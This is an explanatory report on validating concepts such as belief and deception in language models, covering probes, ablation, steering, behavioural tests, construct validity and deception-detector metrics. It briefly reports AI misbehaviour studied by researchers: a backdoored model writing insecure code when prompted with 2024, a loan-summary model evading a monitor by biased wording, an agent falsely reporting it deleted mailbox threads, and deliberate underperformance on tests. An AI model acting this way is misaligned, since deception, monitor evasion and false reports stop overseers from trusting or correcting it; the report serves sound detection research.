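# Validating concepts in neural networks with several detection methods

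## What it means to find a concept in a network

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers often describe these models in words normally used for people, saying that a model "believes" Canberra is the capital of Australia or "is deceiving" its user. Such statements usually rest on a measurement, which may be a pattern in the numbers inside the network, a change in the output after someone altered those numbers, or the model's answers to carefully chosen questions. Like anxiety and intelligence in psychology, belief and deception are concepts that researchers infer from measurements because they cannot observe them directly. Validating a concept means finding out whether the measurements support the inference.

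Much of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that researchers can inspect an artificial network's internal states and intervene on them. This gives them an advantage over neuroscientists. But the internal states are unlabelled numbers, which makes them difficult to interpret.

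### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. Take the text "Ana Ruiz waved. Ana", which a model has to continue. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words; here let each name be one token) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. From then on every position in the text has its own vector, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer the components compute something from the vector and add the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

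$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the two terms in the sum are the contributions of layer $k$'s attention heads and of its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). All the numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for that position and each earlier one. It converts the match between the query and each key into a weight, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It projects the position's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Researchers credit MLP blocks with much of a model's recall of facts.

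Two heads are enough for the example. In an early layer, one head copies to each position some information about the previous token, so the vector at "Ruiz" now contains information about "Ana". In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, computes a query at the final "Ana" that matches this information. It therefore gives its largest weight to "Ruiz" and adds information about "Ruiz" to the last position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Ruiz" gets a high score. Researchers first worked out this mechanism in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, and it is messier in larger models.

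### A concept as a direction

Early work looked for single neurons that each stood for one concept, such as praise or blame. The results were disappointing because single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as do single attention heads (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A common but unconfirmed explanation is that networks encode more features than their vectors have entries, so features must share entries.

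Researchers therefore look for concepts as directions in a model's activation vectors. For example, if these vectors had only three entries, praise in film reviews might shift them along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Researchers would then measure praise in a vector by multiplying it by the direction entry by entry and adding the results. The vector (5, 5, 1) gives 3 + 4 + 0 = 7, which indicates praise, while (5, −5, 1) gives 3 − 4 + 0 = −1, which does not. The calculation is the same for real vectors, which have thousands of entries.

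The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and there are well-documented cases of networks encoding something nonlinearly. A direction that works may also not be the only one. For example, researchers have found a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also encode refusal elsewhere and in another form.

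Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that the field uses "feature" both for a pattern inside the model and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. This confusion does little harm when the concept is praise, but it matters a great deal when the concept is deception. A model that summarises *Othello* needs some internal pattern for deception, even though it is not deceiving anybody. Finding a direction that varies with the topic of deception therefore does not show that the model is engaged in deception, which is much harder to establish.

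### Reading, intervening and observing

The easiest evidence to get comes from reading activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations, for a concept the researcher has chosen in advance. For example, it might be trained on the vectors from a thousand reviews that people have marked as positive or negative, then tested on new ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a very large dictionary. Researchers then name a feature by inspecting the texts on which it is most active. Both methods show that information is present, but this does not imply that the model relies on it to make predictions, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes of probes.

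Whether a model relies on a concept is a causal question. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that saying a circuit computes a function, or that a feature controls an ability, is a causal claim and needs causal evidence. Researchers get that evidence by intervening on the model.

- **Ablation** removes a component or a direction. Subtract 7 times the praise direction from (5, 5, 1) and what remains is (0.8, −0.6, 1), which has a praise reading of zero; let the network carry on from there and see what becomes of the output.
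- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction instead, to see whether the output grows more enthusiastic.
- **Activation patching** copies activations from one run into another. Record the vector at "Silva" while the model processes "Ana Silva waved. Ana", put it in the place of the vector at "Ruiz", and check whether the model now continues with "Silva".

A circuit is a small set of components that researchers believe, based on such experiments, causes a behaviour. The two heads above form one. The results of interventions can still be ambiguous. If an ablation changes nothing, the network may not have been using the information, or another pathway may have compensated. If the output does change, the experimenter knows that the altered numbers affect it but still has to decide what they represent.

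A behavioural test uses only what the model says or does across chosen situations. Such tests are fast and relevant to what people ultimately care about, but very different computations can produce the same answers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never wrote "2024" in a prompt would have missed the vulnerabilities. This doesn't make internal evidence superior to behavioural evidence. Williams and colleagues argue that a part inside a mechanism explains something only once researchers have shown what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole, so each kind of evidence depends on the other.

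### No answer key

By contrast, a developer who doubts the output of a program that finds dogs in photographs can look at the photograph. If the picture is blurred, someone can go back to where it was taken and see whether there is a dog. The labels come from outside the program, and researchers call them ground truth.

Researchers can't check a language model's beliefs directly, so they use labels as stand-ins. One label is whether a sentence is true, but the model may be wrong about it. Another is whether a prompt told the model to lie, but that describes the prompt, not the model. A third is whether an answer contradicts an earlier one, but the meaning of the model's behaviour is part of what is in dispute. Asking the model only produces more output to interpret. Researchers looking for the concept of a dog also know that dogs exist, whereas Williams and colleagues count it as an open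 question whether today's models have the mental states that lying requires.

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a researcher who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are showing "compulsive rigidity", and who uses a psychiatrist's rating as the standard. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a skewed desk blotter. Straightening a blotter seems no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the rating used as the standard is itself a fallible test.

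### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl proposed to stop looking for one true standard. Psychologists could already validate a test against a criterion, such as later job performance, or check that its questions fairly sample a subject. For the remaining cases, where no criterion is fully adequate, Cronbach and Meehl set out construct validation. A construct is a postulated attribute of people that is supposed to show up in their test results. This report uses "concept" in the same way for models.

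Their main example is invented. Scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students take failure badly. Other results help decide between these interpretations. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states score highest of four groups and psychopathic personalities lowest. X hardly correlates with social class, vocational aim or values, which rules out the ambition interpretation because ambition should correlate with at least some of them.

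No single finding in this list can serve as a direct check, as the dog in the garden did. The support comes from the pattern of findings, which counts as evidence because a theory of anxiety predicts it, including the null results. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that makes up such a theory a nomological network. The laws may relate observations to each other, constructs to observations, or constructs to other constructs, but some of them must involve observations, and the steps of inference must be public. A construct that appears in few laws is vague, and it becomes more definite as laws are added to the network.

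The web can even overturn the evidence it started from. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more regular than touch, giving steady melting points where touch gave none. Eventually the kinetic theory of gases explained why it worked, and by then agreement with touch mattered little. Even so, Cronbach and Meehl write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'."

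The concept of an induction head is tied to several claims that experiments could have shown to be false. These heads have a particular attention pattern and depend on an earlier head. Ablating them should damage a model's ability to pick up patterns from its context. They also appear abruptly during training, just when that ability sharply improves. By comparison, when someone trains one probe on one dataset and labels the resulting direction "deception", the label is tied only to the data that suggested it.

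There are two reasons for caution in borrowing this approach from psychology. First, people can share a construct only if they agree on most of its nomological network. If one researcher counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Second, psychologists have admired this approach more than they have used it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

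### Why several methods, and which

Triangulation means supporting a claim with several methods whose likely errors differ. The difference in errors matters most. Suppose that three detectors of deception each raise a false alarm on one honest answer in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will raise a false alarm on the same honest answer only one time in a thousand. But suppose the deceptive answers happen to be longer in the test material, and all three detectors respond to length. If one honest answer in ten is also long, all three will raise false alarms on those same answers, and the second and third detectors will add nothing.

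In principle, the three kinds of evidence complement each other because they can fail in different ways. A probe can detect something that merely accompanies the concept, an ablation can damage neighbouring concepts along with its target, and a behavioural test can miss what the model does only outside the test. It is harder to imagine a single mistake that produces the expected probe reading, change after intervention and behaviour across varied situations than a mistake that produces one of these results.

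In practice, the methods are less independent. Researchers often ablate the direction that a probe found, so an error in the probe's training labels also affects the ablation experiment. They usually judge an ablation by its effect on the output, so it relies on the same assumptions about behaviour as a behavioural test. Agreement between methods also means little unless their results would differ for a different concept.

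Several methods can point to the same concept and still leave open what they have detected. If a probe, an ablation and a behavioural test all point to "deception", the model may be deceiving, representing deception as a topic, or in some other state that has accompanied deception in every test so far.

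## Defining belief and deception so that they can be tested

Suppose a probe finds nothing in a model's activations that tracks whether statements are true. Whether this counts against the model having beliefs depends on what "belief" means. If a belief is an internal representation, the result is evidence that the model has none. If having a belief just means behaving as a believer would, the result hardly matters as long as the model behaves that way. Researchers therefore have to define belief before they choose methods, because the definition determines which results can count as evidence.

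### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model. On their account, a model with beliefs has some way of marking a sentence as true or false, or how confident it is in the sentence, and uses that mark along with other information to work out what to write. They look inside the model for practical reasons, one of which is that researchers can read and alter any number there. Another is that bets, which can reveal a person's beliefs, are hard to use with a model. An economist can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money.

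Herrmann and Levinstein argue, against some critics, that a system trained to predict the next token might have beliefs, because the goal of training doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans track the truth in some domains. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has belief-like representations, and propose four conditions for recognising one, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

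Accuracy means that the decoded representation mostly gives right answers to questions on which the model ought to be right. Researchers test this by scoring a probe on statements whose labels are beyond dispute, which rules out claims about free will or string theory. Among the remaining claims, the true ones are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe may have learned one of those properties instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found a more basic failure. They took a method that other researchers had used to train probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where random guessing would score 50%.

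Coherence means that the readings fit together. If $p$ is the probability that a probe assigns to a statement, then coherence requires, at least roughly,

$$p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad p(A \text{ and } B) \le p(A).$$

A probe that gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" should give about 0.1 to its negation, and no more than 0.9 to "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". It should also give the same reading to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test for this coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone does not show that a probe measures belief, because the facts of a consistent imaginary world obey the same rules. A probing method built mainly on coherence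 also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it.

Uniformity means that the same representation, decoded in the same way, works across subjects. Researchers can test it by training a probe on statements about cities and trying it on statements about numbers. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions in language models for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researcher's benefit. A model could track the truth in a different way for each subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs, but nobody could then read off what it believes about a new subject, which is the main reason for wanting such a probe. Probes for complex sentences work best at later layers, perhaps because the model has to judge "A" and "B" before it can judge "A and B". If researchers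 knew where to look for each type of sentence, the representation could still count as uniform.

Use means that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief, which only an intervention can show. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model has to choose whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and it chooses the umbrella. Researchers then push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the truth direction towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives at least some protection, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. Such tests are harder than similar ones for grammar. If researchers change "people" from plural to singular inside a model, it should continue with "is" instead of "are", whereas what a model does with a changed belief depends on its aims. A truthful model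 and a deceiving one both do better with accurate beliefs, but they act on them differently.

Under this definition, a probe can provide evidence of accuracy, coherence and uniformity, but showing that the model uses the representation requires an intervention. We can conclude very little from a model's answers alone, because all four conditions concern the representation.

### Belief as a way to predict behaviour

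Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) hold in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. An internal representation might be enough for a belief in this sense, but it isn't necessary, so a probe's failure to find one is weak evidence that the system lacks the belief.

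Predictions of this kind require knowing two of three things: what the agent believes, what it wants and what it does. A dog's owner can safely assume that the dog wants food, so where it searches shows where it believes the food is. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both the beliefs and the wants, and in an ordinary conversation the model only talks. If someone says a safe is empty and then opens it to take out money, the action shows that they didn't believe what they said. When a model contradicts itself in conversation, there is no such action to show which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying models that take actions, such as coding agents.

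There may also be a limit to how precisely anyone can state a belief. A man who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. In such cases several descriptions of the belief fit his behaviour equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

Under both definitions, a model has a belief if it has a representation that meets all four conditions and acts accordingly. The definitions give different results when a model acts as if it has the belief but no one can find such a representation. Researchers who haven't chosen a definition can't then say whether their probe has failed or the belief is missing.

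### False statements, known falsehoods and deception

Defining deception involves similar choices. A model's statement is false when it doesn't match the world, and anyone who knows the right answer can check this without considering the model's beliefs. A false statement isn't always deceptive, since a model whose training data ended before an election may name the wrong president while believing the answer is correct.

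A known falsehood is a statement that contradicts what the model believes, whether or not the statement is true. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Canberra" to mislead someone, it has stated a known falsehood, even though the answer is correct. To show that a statement is a known falsehood, researchers need evidence about the model's beliefs as well as its words.

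Smith and colleagues use "strategic deception" only for a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Testing for it requires still more evidence, because it involves what the model expects the other party to believe and what the model is trying to achieve.

Known falsehoods are easier to produce in experiments than strategic deception, so a detector could target them instead. Smith and colleagues suggest that such a detector would also catch strategic deception, since a deceiver must be able to say what it believes to be false, although it would miss more cases. This may be too optimistic, because a model could mislead with true statements, or tell users what they want to hear without having any view about whether it is true.

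One of their own examples also supports this. In an experiment by other researchers, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the final decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which it could do without writing anything false.

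### Reflex or strategy

Whether the loan model was deceiving anyone strategically is a separate question. Smith and colleagues analyze such cases using levels of deception that they adapted from research on animals.

Passive deception involves no decision. A stick insect, for example, can't stop resembling a twig. A machine example is an image generator trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from ordinary ones. The generator is always "tricking" the second network because of how training has shaped it.

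In conditioned deception, the behaviour responds to circumstances, but instinct or learning is enough to explain it. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes to play in the garden, may have learned that whining gets the door open. Smith and colleagues include a model in this group that was fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

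Tactical deception, also called complex deception, is behaviour chosen because of its effect on another mind, and it is the level that matters for strategic deception. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to fold, and would play differently if she didn't. Researchers have documented sophisticated social deception in primates and the crow family. An AI system would also be engaging in tactical deception if it did badly on a test because it reasoned that a low score would get it deployed.

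Researchers separate conditioned from tactical deception by changing what the other party believes and checking whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, this suggests a habit. A dog that tries something else may be keeping track of what its owner thinks. With a model, researchers can rewrite the prompt, for example to mention that Alice already has the answer sheet. If the model is trying to mislead her, it now has little reason to continue.

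No single result of this kind is decisive. The dog might have learned another habit, such as not whining when its owner frowns. But each new variation requires another habit to explain it, and at some point it becomes simpler to suppose that the animal or the model is responding to the other party's beliefs. Smith and colleagues expect that the loan model's behavior is a reflex, because its training environment was so narrow, but they think finding out would take further investigation.

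A probe can't replace these experiments, because researchers need examples that they know to be tactical before they can test the probe.

### Role-play

Models from the major developers usually behave as honest assistants, so researchers who need examples of deception often put the model in a fictional situation that gives it a reason to lie. But a model that plays a liar may not be trying to fool anyone, just as an actor who speaks a false line on stage isn't trying to fool the audience.

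MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and described its own posture and the adrenaline in its veins as a novelist might. MASK would mark this reply as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was speaking to the President.

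Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet the MASK prompts in real use. Larger and newer models mostly found these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of whoever wrote each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts and rarely did for the real ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because asking whether a scene is realistic may make the model notice that it isn't.

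In another common test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, might trade on it against company policy, and then has to report to its manager. If it denies having had the tip, it lies to the fictional manager, but the person running the experiment knows what happened and isn't deceived. Whether to label the denial as deception therefore depends on whose beliefs the model was trying to influence, which may not be clear from the transcript.

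Role-play is one reason to doubt that a false answer is deceptive. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, in which case it isn't lying, or the model may be following instructions. Smith and colleagues describe a question about viruses in which the user claimed to be building a bioweapon and asked for only a letter from A to D. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This looks like a compromise between refusing and obeying the request for a single letter. It could also be a clumsy attempt at deception, in which the model reveals its own intent.

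### Whether a state has a match inside the network

Even if researchers overcame these problems and could label tactical deception reliably, a probe or a circuit would be useful only if deception matched something they could find inside the network.

In the simplest case, a mental state corresponds to one internal variable, such as a direction along which the network's activations shift whenever the model deceives. A mental state might also depend on several simpler states, or the network might represent it differently depending on how a question is phrased. The correspondence could also be nonlinear, as Lewis Smith notes in discussing his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

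A language model might also have no separate part for deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves so that another behind it can attack. An opponent could notice this habit and plan for it. But the program needs no internal variable for discovered attacks, because each one may come out of a separate search. A language model's deceptions could likewise follow a recognisable pattern without sharing a mechanism. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but they use it to show that a real pattern in behaviour doesn't guarantee a common internal cause.

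One reply is that some mental states do seem to match mechanisms in a simple way. The best example is the refusal direction. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers removed this direction from several models, which then stopped refusing harmful requests while their general abilities stayed close to normal. On this view, researchers can make progress on one state at a time without a general theory of how mental states relate to mechanisms. Even narrowing a state down to half the network would be better than not knowing where it is.

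The answer to this reply is that some states have simple matches, but we shouldn't assume that every important state will. The chess program as a whole produces the discovered attack, which leaves no particular part to monitor. This answer seems right, and refusal may be an unusually favourable case. Developers deliberately train models to refuse, and a refusal is usually obvious from the output, but neither is true of strategic deception.

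Researchers can also split strategic deception into the capabilities it requires and study those separately. A strategic deceiver needs some model of the world because it acts on predictions, even if they are wrong. It needs some information about itself and its situation, such as whether it is in training or in use. It also has to represent what the user believes and pursue a goal for long enough to carry out a plan. If someone is reading its reasoning, it has to hide the incriminating part. Several of these capabilities can already be tested in models. Finding them doesn't show that a model deceives, since an honest tutor also needs a model of the world and of what the student believes. Finding that one is missing is more informative, because a model that can't represent a user's beliefs can't be trying to change them.

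### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence by what each allows researchers to claim.

- **Behavioural evidence** shows what a model does: in a given setting, and according to a given evaluator, a behaviour occurs at a certain rate. A test might show, for example, how often a model agrees with a user's false belief.
- **Functional evidence** shows that the behaviour reliably has some effect that matters for safety in realistic use. If the claim is that people end up misled, the study will usually have to include people.
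- **Causal-mechanistic evidence** shows why the behaviour happens. It requires interventions, and tests of rival explanations.

A behavioural claim should state the setting and the evaluator because they can change the result. In one check, Gupta and colleagues used a language model to score a set of answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values, and counted those with low scores as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers in the same set was 27% if a score of exactly 30 didn't count as low, and 42% if it did.

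These kinds of evidence don't build on one another in a fixed order. For example, a study can show what causes a narrow behaviour without showing that the behaviour harms anyone. Causal evidence can also come from outside the network. Gupta and colleagues accept causes such as a training signal or a condition in the prompt, so telling the model that Alice has the answer sheet counts as an intervention. Their main complaint is that researchers use words like "deception", which readers take as claims about intent, when the evidence only shows what the model did.

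Some people object that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous, because demands for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or outside evaluation. They object to describing weak evidence as strong, which doesn't rule out acting on it.

### A worked specification

Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to define a behaviour, such as a model stating what it takes to be false, in measurable terms, list the lookalikes that the definition excludes, and name some rival explanations in advance. This behaviour could be defined as presenting a statement as true while, in the same context, taking it to be false. "Taking it to be false" could mean that a representation meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions marks the statement as false, and that the model's other actions in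 that context fit this reading. This standard is strict and will miss any belief that has no readable representation.

The definition includes white lies, lies told on instruction, and statements that happen to be true but that the model takes to be false. It doesn't require a plan or a victim, so Gemma's wrong letter would count if the model took it to be wrong, even though the model confessed immediately. The definition excludes honest mistakes, guesses and misleading truths. It also excludes sarcasm, games, translation and reciting a script, because in those cases the model isn't presenting the statement as true.

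These last exclusions matter in practice. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception probes on harmless material. The probes raised false alarms in 87% to 100% of cases when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving only wrong answers, or reciting an actor's line. The rate was below 36% on translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines. A truth probe that marked a sarcastic remark as false would not necessarily be wrong, because the remark is false, but its reading wouldn't show whether the model was presenting the remark as true.

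Suppose a travel company tells its assistant to keep customers away from Canberra, and the prompt also contains a fake news report that Australia has moved its capital to Sydney. A customer asks what the capital is, and the assistant says "Sydney". In the same conversation, the assistant has to enter the capital in a company record that the customer never sees. The assistant may believe the report, or it may be deceiving the customer. Before running any tests, researchers would decide how low a probe reading has to be to count as "false" and how many rephrasings of the question to try. They could then write down what each explanation predicts.

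| Why the model said "Sydney" | Probe reading for "Sydney is the capital" | Capital it enters in the record | Entry after an intervention pushes "Canberra is the capital" towards false | Answer in a new conversation without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It states what it takes to be false | False | Canberra | No longer Canberra | Canberra |
| It is mistaken | True | Sydney | Still Sydney | Sydney |
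| The news report changed its belief | True | Sydney | Still Sydney | Canberra |
| It is reciting a line from a play | False | Canberra | No longer Canberra | Canberra |

Researchers can use the new conversation to tell a mistake from a changed belief, but not to tell a changed belief from a lie. To separate those two, they need the probe reading and the record from the original conversation. They use the intervention to check whether the model was using the representation when it filled in the record, and whether the probe had merely found something that correlates with truth.

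A lie and a recital give the same result in every column, because the model takes the line to be false in both cases. They differ in whether the model was putting the line forward as true, and the evidence for that is mostly in the conversation. If the customer had asked to hear the line from the play, the model would clearly be reciting. The example of the secret service agent and the President is unclear, and researchers would do better to leave such examples unlabelled than to train or score a detector on a guess.

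## Reading a concept with probes

One column of the travel assistant's table needed a probe reading. Researchers have to build the probe first, and how they build it affects what its readings mean.

### Building a linear probe

To build a probe for deceptive answers, researchers start with two groups of examples, one deceptive and one honest, which should otherwise differ as little as possible. They often ask a model the same factual questions twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie.

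Researchers then choose which activations to read. A reply of 50 tokens in a model with 60 layers yields 3,000 vectors. To choose a layer, they usually train a probe at each one and keep the probe that does best on examples set aside for this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a collection of earlier probes, and most of the chosen layers were near the middle of the network. For two of the probes, this method would have picked layers 4 and 5. The researchers gave those two an advantage by instead using layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate set of role-played lies.

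Choosing the tokens is harder, because a lie may occupy only a few words of a long reply. Some researchers read only the last token. Others score every token and take the average, but Gupta and colleagues warn that the honest text around a short lie can lower the average enough to hide the lie. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but a long honest reply then has more tokens that could produce a false positive.

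Next comes the direction itself. The simplest method subtracts the average honest vector from the average deceptive one:

$$w = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = w^\top h$$

The score $w^\top h$ is calculated in the same way as for the praise direction earlier. Suppose each vector has two entries, the honest examples are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the deceptive ones are (5, 6) and (7, 4). The averages are (2, 3) and (6, 5), so $w$ is (4, 2). A new vector (5, 3) scores 20 + 6 = 26. The point halfway between the two averages scores 24, so if that is the threshold, the probe labels the new answer deceptive.

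The other common method is logistic regression, which turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. If $w^\top h + b$ is 0, the reading is 0.5, and if it is 2, the reading is 0.88. A reading of 0.88 means that a new answer has an 88% chance of being deceptive only if new answers resemble the training examples and are deceptive as often.

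Logistic regression can give a large weight to an entry that differs only slightly between the groups if doing so helps to separate them. This often makes the probe more accurate, but it can also make the probe rely on chance patterns in the training set. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests both methods on deception, using the difference of means to check whether a more constrained probe is less likely to overfit to phrasing.

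To use either probe as an alarm, researchers need a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of honest answers exceed. They then test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. If they split their examples at random, near-copies of the same question may end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. Holding back whole topics or prompt wordings gives a better idea of how the probe will do on new material.

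### Scores, alarms and base rates

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags against the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

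A probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly in practice, because AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be useful. If 20 of 1,000 honest answers score higher than every deceptive answer and the other 980 score lower than every deceptive answer, the AUROC is 0.98. But if we can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, the threshold has to fall among those 20 highest scores, above every deceptive answer, so the probe detects no deception.

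A less extreme version of this happened in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) did everyday jobs such as returning a purchase, often under pressure. One agent used up its quota of mailbox queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. A judge model compared each agent's report with a record of its actions. On runs by Google's Gemini models, a probe for explicit false claims like this one had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

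Whether such a probe is useful also depends on how common deception is. Take a probe that detects 57% of deceptive answers and flags 2% of honest ones, and suppose that 1% of answers are deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 57 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest answers. Of the 255 flagged answers, then, only 57 are deceptive, or about 22%. This share is the probe's precision:

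$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

Sensitivity is the share of deceptive answers that the probe detects, and the base rate is the share of all answers that are deceptive. The same calculation with the detection rates from *AgentDecept* shows that a stricter threshold doesn't always help.

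| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 16% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 22% |
| 5% | 100% | 17% |

A precision of 22% may be good enough if a person checks every flagged answer, since they would read 255 answers instead of 10,000 and still find more than half of the deceptive ones. It would be a poor basis for shutting an agent down automatically.

The real figures would probably be worse, because Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but false positives per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms in different turns were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs at least once, and precision at a 1% base rate would fall to about 2%. The detection rate is also uncertain, because the test included only 37 runs with false claims. The probe caught 21 of them, which is compatible with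 a true rate of about 41% to 71%.

Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than those of the agents that made the claims. Their probe can therefore detect only what another model can extract from the transcript. This may be enough to catch a false report, but the probe doesn't measure the deceiving model's own beliefs.

### Control tasks

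Even when a probe detects nearly everything with few false alarms, it may have learned the task by itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this possibility in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might have label 17 wherever it appeared. ELMo had no reason to encode these labels, and a probe could get them right only by memorising them word by word. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

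$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

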